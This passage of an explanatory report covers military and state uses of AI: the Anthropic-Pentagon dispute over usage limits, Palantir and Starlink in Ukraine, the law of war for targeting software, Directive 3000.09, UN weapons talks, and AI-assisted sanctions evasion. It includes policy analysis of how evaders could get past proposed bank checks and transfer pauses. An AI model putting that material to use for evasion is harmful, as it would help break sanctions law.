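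Anthropic's supporters worry about the precedent. In October, 17 former security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations told the appeals court that companies would be afraid to set safeguards if the Pentagon could apply the label over any limit it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. National Law Review adds that the ruling could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer for not paying, because that could "deny" the government its product.

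Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon can buy AI elsewhere, and Lin ruled that it can. The label goes further because it also affects the Pentagon's contractors. The appeals judges doubted that the label had harmed Anthropic much, since the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion after the ban. A small supplier that depended on defence work would find it much harder to refuse the Pentagon.

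The disagreement about who decides is about what should happen when a new capability arrives before a law about it. The Pentagon's position is stronger if Congress can act in time, because a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation when the company can change them at will and voters can't remove its chief executive. Otherwise, the company's refusal may be the only limit for a while.

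A company's limits on military use of its AI may not last. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after its staff protested, but the Pentagon now uses Google's models, among others. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

OpenAI, one of those suppliers, said in July that its Pentagon contracts set similar limits, allowing no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear why the Pentagon accepted these terms after rejecting Anthropic's. OpenAI's contracts may define the banned uses by existing law, which would leave the government to interpret them, or the Pentagon may have objected mainly to Anthropic's manner. Amodei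 called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published, but he runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic.

### Palantir, Ukraine and dependence on suppliers

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's army had no software of its own to combine intelligence in real time. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2024 at least 18 American technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian needs. Palantir supplied software to combine data, SpaceX supplied satellite internet and others supplied images.

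Bienvenue and colleagues argue that this is a new kind of dependence. Arms manufacturers have long been public companies, but Palantir keeps control of software that is part of the army's decision-making. Its market value depends partly on how well its products seem to perform in war, so its interests may differ from Ukraine's. Some companies also tried to influence what intelligence the Ukrainians asked for. The article describes this as a shift of sovereign authority from the state to companies, but it gives no case in which Palantir withheld its software or overruled a Ukrainian commander.

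SpaceX provides a clearer example, though it involves communications and not AI. In September 2023 Elon Musk, who runs the company, said it had refused an emergency request to switch on its Starlink service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because Ukraine evidently meant to attack the Russian fleet there. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A supplier's decision therefore affected a military operation.

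Ukraine responded by building its own system, Delta, which began as a single-purpose digital map and now serves most of the army. Delta lets Ukraine keep control of its battlefield picture, though it still uses foreign satellites and data.

The Pentagon's dependence on Palantir may be harder to end than its dependence on Anthropic was. The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven within about seven months, even by the slowest account, because another language model can do much the same job. Replacing Maven itself would mean reconnecting well over 100 data sources and retraining more than 100,000 users. Palantir has not publicly refused a military use as Anthropic did, so nobody has tested how much bargaining power this dependence gives the company.

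Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. That would make it harder for one company to build a hidden loyalty into the software or cut off an army's access in wartime. It would do less to protect the public from the government, because a company's refusal to do the work would be less effective if the government could take it to another supplier.

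### Countries with and without these systems

Targeting software helps most when a country can strike more targets than it can find. If a country can strike 500 targets a day but its analysts find only 100, software that finds 1,000 lets it strike 500 instead of 100. A country that finds 30 targets a day but can strike only 20 gains just a better choice of which 20 to hit. On this reasoning, AI widens the gap between strong and weak air forces. The weaker country may also find it harder to hide its own forces.

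Ukraine is a partial exception, because it has large numbers of cheap drones and video from thousands of crews. For an army like that, software that helps crews recognise camouflaged vehicles can partly make up for a shortage of expensive weapons.

Countries and alliances can also buy access, as Poland and NATO have done with Maven. They then depend on an American company for the software and on American officials for much of the intelligence. This can help an ally a great deal but leave it less free to act against Washington's wishes.

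Open-weight models narrow the gap in software. No supplier can cut off the Russian developers and Chinese researchers who build on them, whereas OpenAI could ban accounts linked to North Korea's remote workers. A sanctions evader could also use open-weight models to forge invoices without any AI company seeing the requests.

Open-weight models make countries more equal at reading, writing and coding than at finding targets, striking them or enforcing sanctions. Finding and striking targets also takes satellites, missiles, secure data centres and labelled images of enemy equipment, which don't come with a downloaded model. America's ability to enforce sanctions relies on its position in the world's payment system. The US Treasury can threaten a foreign bank with the loss of its American accounts, and a rival with equally good network-analysis software could not.

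### Could governments turn these tools on their own citizens?

Software that links companies through shared addresses, phone numbers and payments can link people the same way. An investigator looking for a shell company's hidden owner and a security service looking for a protest's organisers would both search for the person who connects the others. The California court record documents Anthropic's fear that the government might use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but no instance of the government doing so.

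China has used this kind of system on its own people. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app fed a platform that combined personal records and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. A subsidiary of a state-owned military electronics company developed the app.

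In a milder example, the Dutch government's SyRI system linked government records, such as those on tax, benefits and housing, to find people likely to commit fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using it. The case shows that a court can stop such a system when citizens know about it and can sue.

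False alarms, already a burden for banks, would affect far more people if a government used AI for domestic surveillance. Wrongly flagging 1 per cent of 260 million adults would affect about 2.6 million people. A contract that bans mass surveillance may not prevent such surveillance, because a company in Anthropic's position cannot see what the military asks its model to do and would probably learn of a breach only if someone inside the government told it.

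## What rules limit these uses, and who can enforce them?

The law of war still applies when software proposes a strike, and sanctions law still applies when a model writes a forged invoice. Newer rules on military AI leave a gap because most cover weapons that choose their own targets, while the software reportedly used in Iran and Gaza recommended targets for people to approve. States that break any of these rules seldom face a court. It is more likely that a bank, parts supplier or AI company will refuse to deal with them.

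### How the law of war applies to software that only advises

The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires armies to tell civilians from combatants and civilian buildings from military ones, and to attack only military targets.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

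These duties fall on people, who can't hand them over to software. Even if a program gives the imaginary missile launcher beside the warehouse a 95 per cent score, the officer should probably send a second drone for a closer look if it could get there before the launcher leaves. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean what is practical in the circumstances. An officer who sees a launcher about to fire may have to act on one image, but a staff that draws up a target list weeks before a war can't use urgency to justify doing the same.

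Software also changes which precautions are feasible. A staff that could have called up last week's satellite image in seconds but didn't has a weaker defence than one that would have had to wait two days for it. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 obliges planners to pick the one that endangers civilians least, and a list that ranks strikes by speed and fuel doesn't show which one that is.

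Article 52 also requires armies to presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt. That presumption does little good if an old record leaves staff with no doubt, as seems to have happened at Minab.

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use. A missile clearly needs such a review, but it is less clear whether a program that recommends using one does, because the treaty does not define these terms. The program could be considered part of a method of warfare because it changes how an army chooses targets, or it could be considered only a better source of information. A government that accepted the first argument would have to repeat the review often if it adopted new AI models as quickly as the Pentagon wants to, within 30 days of their public release.

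More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Distinction and the basic precautions still bind them as customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 is also customary law, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue rewrite

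The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

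The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision. An office that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. "Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

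Maven falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each strike. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has chosen, but it governs the missile's design, not how the target got on a list. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, described the problem at the September congressional hearing that Oliverio reported on: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

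CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. This would improve coverage of systems that run whole strikes by themselves. But it would still leave out Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because the test would still be whether a system can act without further human intervention. To cover software that advises a human, a rule would have to address what the approving officer sees, how long the officer has to decide, and what records the software keeps.

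On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had not published an update by the end of September, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use and calls for AI that people can monitor and correct. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this rule as referring to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, which was the issue in the Anthropic dispute.

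The cancellation of President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its guidance drew less attention. That guidance was one of the few American rules that clearly covered advisory systems. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff. The Trump memorandum orders a replacement policy and a classified annex, so the public may not learn whether a similar rule survives.

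In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. It would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Depending on the final definitions, these records could show how often reviewers catch a bad recommendation from Maven.

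The bill assigns testing to the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither had become law by 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

Federal law already requires the Pentagon to run a centre for preventing civilian harm, but in May the department's inspector general found that the wider programme had lost staff, that funding for its civilian-harm database had ended and that its senior committee had stopped meeting.

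### What governments agreed in 2026

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI, with Russia and North Korea voting against. It affirmed that international law applies to such AI at every stage, from design to use, and it covered decision-support systems as well as weapons. A second resolution, a year later, arranged informal discussions in Geneva during 2026. Neither resolution is legally binding.

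REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, is also voluntary and covers more than weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. The United States and China declined, although the United States had endorsed the previous summit's document in Seoul in 2024.

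Talks that might produce a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. A group of government experts had been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons. The group's last session before the November conference ended on 4 September, and during it the American and Russian delegations had several safeguards removed. One would have required a human to verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. The two delegations also removed requirements that the systems work "predictably" and "reliably".

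The Russian-language outlet RTVI, relaying the same report, adds that the changes took about 15 hours in a closed session. The two countries brought around ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the amendments. The Post relied on unnamed participants, and neither government answered its questions.

The full conference met from 16 to 20 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Early on 21 November, the members settled on a two-year process to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress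 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

Three days later the committee's president told the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). That wording is broad enough to cover decision-support software. The treaty talks are narrower, and even if they fully succeed in 2028, the treaty would probably not cover a system in which a person approves every strike.

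Supporters could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Campaigners took this route with landmines. Most states joined the 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as an army's own targeting software. It covers programs sold for both military and civilian use.

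### Sanctions law and the people it can reach

OFAC has no separate programme for AI, as The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains. Whether a service is allowed depends on what it is and who benefits from it. An American consultant who is barred from advising a Russian company may not sell it the same advice written by a model. Americans also may not provide certain company-formation services to people in Russia, even if the services are automated.

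The bans also cover indirect supply. If an American firm sells a custom AI application to a distributor in Kazakhstan that passes it on to a factory in Russia, the firm may have broken the law because the benefit reaches Russia. Some AI services to Russia remain legal, since the main restriction on software covers consulting, design and certain business and manufacturing programs, with exceptions for some licensed products.

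Sanctions imposed by other countries do not bind the evading state. Russia is not going to prosecute A7, which a Russian state bank helped set up. American law affects A7 indirectly, because the banks that hold its sub-agents' accounts fear losing their own accounts in the United States. UN sanctions legally bind every member state, including Russia, but they depend on each government to apply them.

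After Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea, 11 countries set up their own monitoring team. Arnold wants the team to form a working group on North Korea's use of AI. The proposal is modest, but it could help provide confirmed cases, which banks and researchers lack most.

### Would Arnold's proposals work?

Arnold would also require cloud companies to verify customers who rent enough computing power to run networks of AI agents. But running a shell network probably takes far less computing power than training a large model. If 500 companies each needed ten documents a day, one computer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each document, which a small open-weight model on a good graphics card could manage. A threshold low enough to catch such a network would burden millions of honest users. As with a bank's checks, the verified customer may also be a front company.

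His proposal for AI agents is more promising. An agent that connects to a bank's software would have to present a digital token tied to a verified person. The bank could check the token before each payment and cancel the token if something went wrong. If the same person's token turned up behind 40 supposedly unrelated companies, investigators could link the companies. An evader could hire 40 stand-ins, but would then have to recruit, pay and trust them, which AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The evader could also avoid the check by having staff log in by hand, as A7's staff do.

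The automatic pause would freeze a series of software-initiated transfers that moved too fast for its complexity, such as Arnold's example of money passing through ten jurisdictions in ten seconds. An evader could avoid the pause by making one transfer an hour, which would still move the money through all ten jurisdictions in less than half a day. A7 does not need a chain of transfers, because its sub-agents pay suppliers with money that is already abroad. The pause would be most useful just after a sanctions listing, when the evader has to move money before banks block it. Even then, someone would have to see all ten transfers, and each country's payment operator sees only its own.

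Arnold's plan for banks to pool coded transaction data has more experimental support, since projects Hertha and Aurora both found that a wider view of payments helps. The legal exemption would be harder to arrange because each jurisdiction would have to pass its own. An American exemption, for example, would not free banks from European privacy law. Banks in the places evaders prefer might not take part. Coded records can also identify a customer, because a few exact dates and amounts may match only one person. The exemption would need strict limits to stop governments from using the pool to search for individuals.

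Two less ambitious ideas could start sooner because a bank's own regulator could require them. The first is software that checks whether trade documents make sense, for example by flagging a shipment of textiles that weighs as much as heavy machinery. Such checks would be suited to detecting the A7 method of relabelling goods while keeping the total price the same. The second is for large banks to hire outside testers to attack their screening systems with AI. These tests would give regulators evidence of what AI can get past, which Arnold's forecasts cannot.

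### Who may use the models?

AI companies decide for themselves whom to serve, within the law. They ban fraud and other crimes in their usage policies and enforce those policies by closing accounts, as OpenAI did with the accounts it linked to North Korean workers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms based in countries it doesn't serve, such as China. This rule resembles OFAC's 50 Percent Rule and can be evaded in the same ways.

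The American government briefly tried a stricter approach. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive, according to the Atlantic Council. The department lifted the restrictions and access returned on 1 July. The government then went back to letting the companies choose their customers.

That summer the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts what the Pentagon buys, and export law did not extend AI restrictions to the subsidiaries. The sales were therefore legal, and the subsidiaries could buy openly, without false owners or forged papers.

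Google says it allows such services in Singapore and Hong Kong, as long as customers do not use its models' output to train rival models. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned companies as customers in places where it can enforce its terms. A customer that one supplier refuses may therefore be able to buy from another.

Rules are also hard to enforce after a sale. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The average is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy office worker might reach in a few months. The Atlantic Council recommends checking ownership through the whole chain of resellers and tracking individuals who move from restricted firms to new ones. Its recommendations draw on the spyware trade, in which companies opened subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls. These checks cannot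 stop someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model from using it.

### Who can act against a state that refuses?

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What they can do if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction and precautions | The state's own courts; in some wars, the International Criminal Court | Prosecute individuals, if a government hands them over |
| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | The state itself | Other states can only protest |
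| Directive 3000.09 | The US defence secretary, with Congress overseeing | Congress can pass laws or withhold money; foreigners can do nothing |
| UN resolutions and REAIM principles | Nobody | Other states can criticise |
| A future treaty on autonomous weapons | Depends on its text | Probably little against states that stay out |
| Sanctions | OFAC and its foreign counterparts | Punish the banks and firms that serve the state |
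| Limits on access to models | AI companies and the US Commerce Department | Close accounts and block sales, but not recall open-weight models |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and national regulators | Fine companies, but not over purely military systems |

The UN Security Council could in theory compel a state to obey the law of war, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its decisions. The International Criminal Court can try people for crimes committed in Ukraine and the Palestinian territories, which have joined it. Iran has not joined, so the court could not examine an American strike there unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction. The court issued an arrest warrant for Putin in 2023, but he could still attend the November summit in Shenzhen because China is not a member either and has no duty to arrest him. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's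 prosecutor and several of its judges, partly over its case against Israeli leaders.

Companies have sometimes acted where courts could not. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some of its cloud and AI services, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the service ran on its own computers, but Israel could look for another supplier. The June memorandum is meant to prevent any company from doing the same to the American military.
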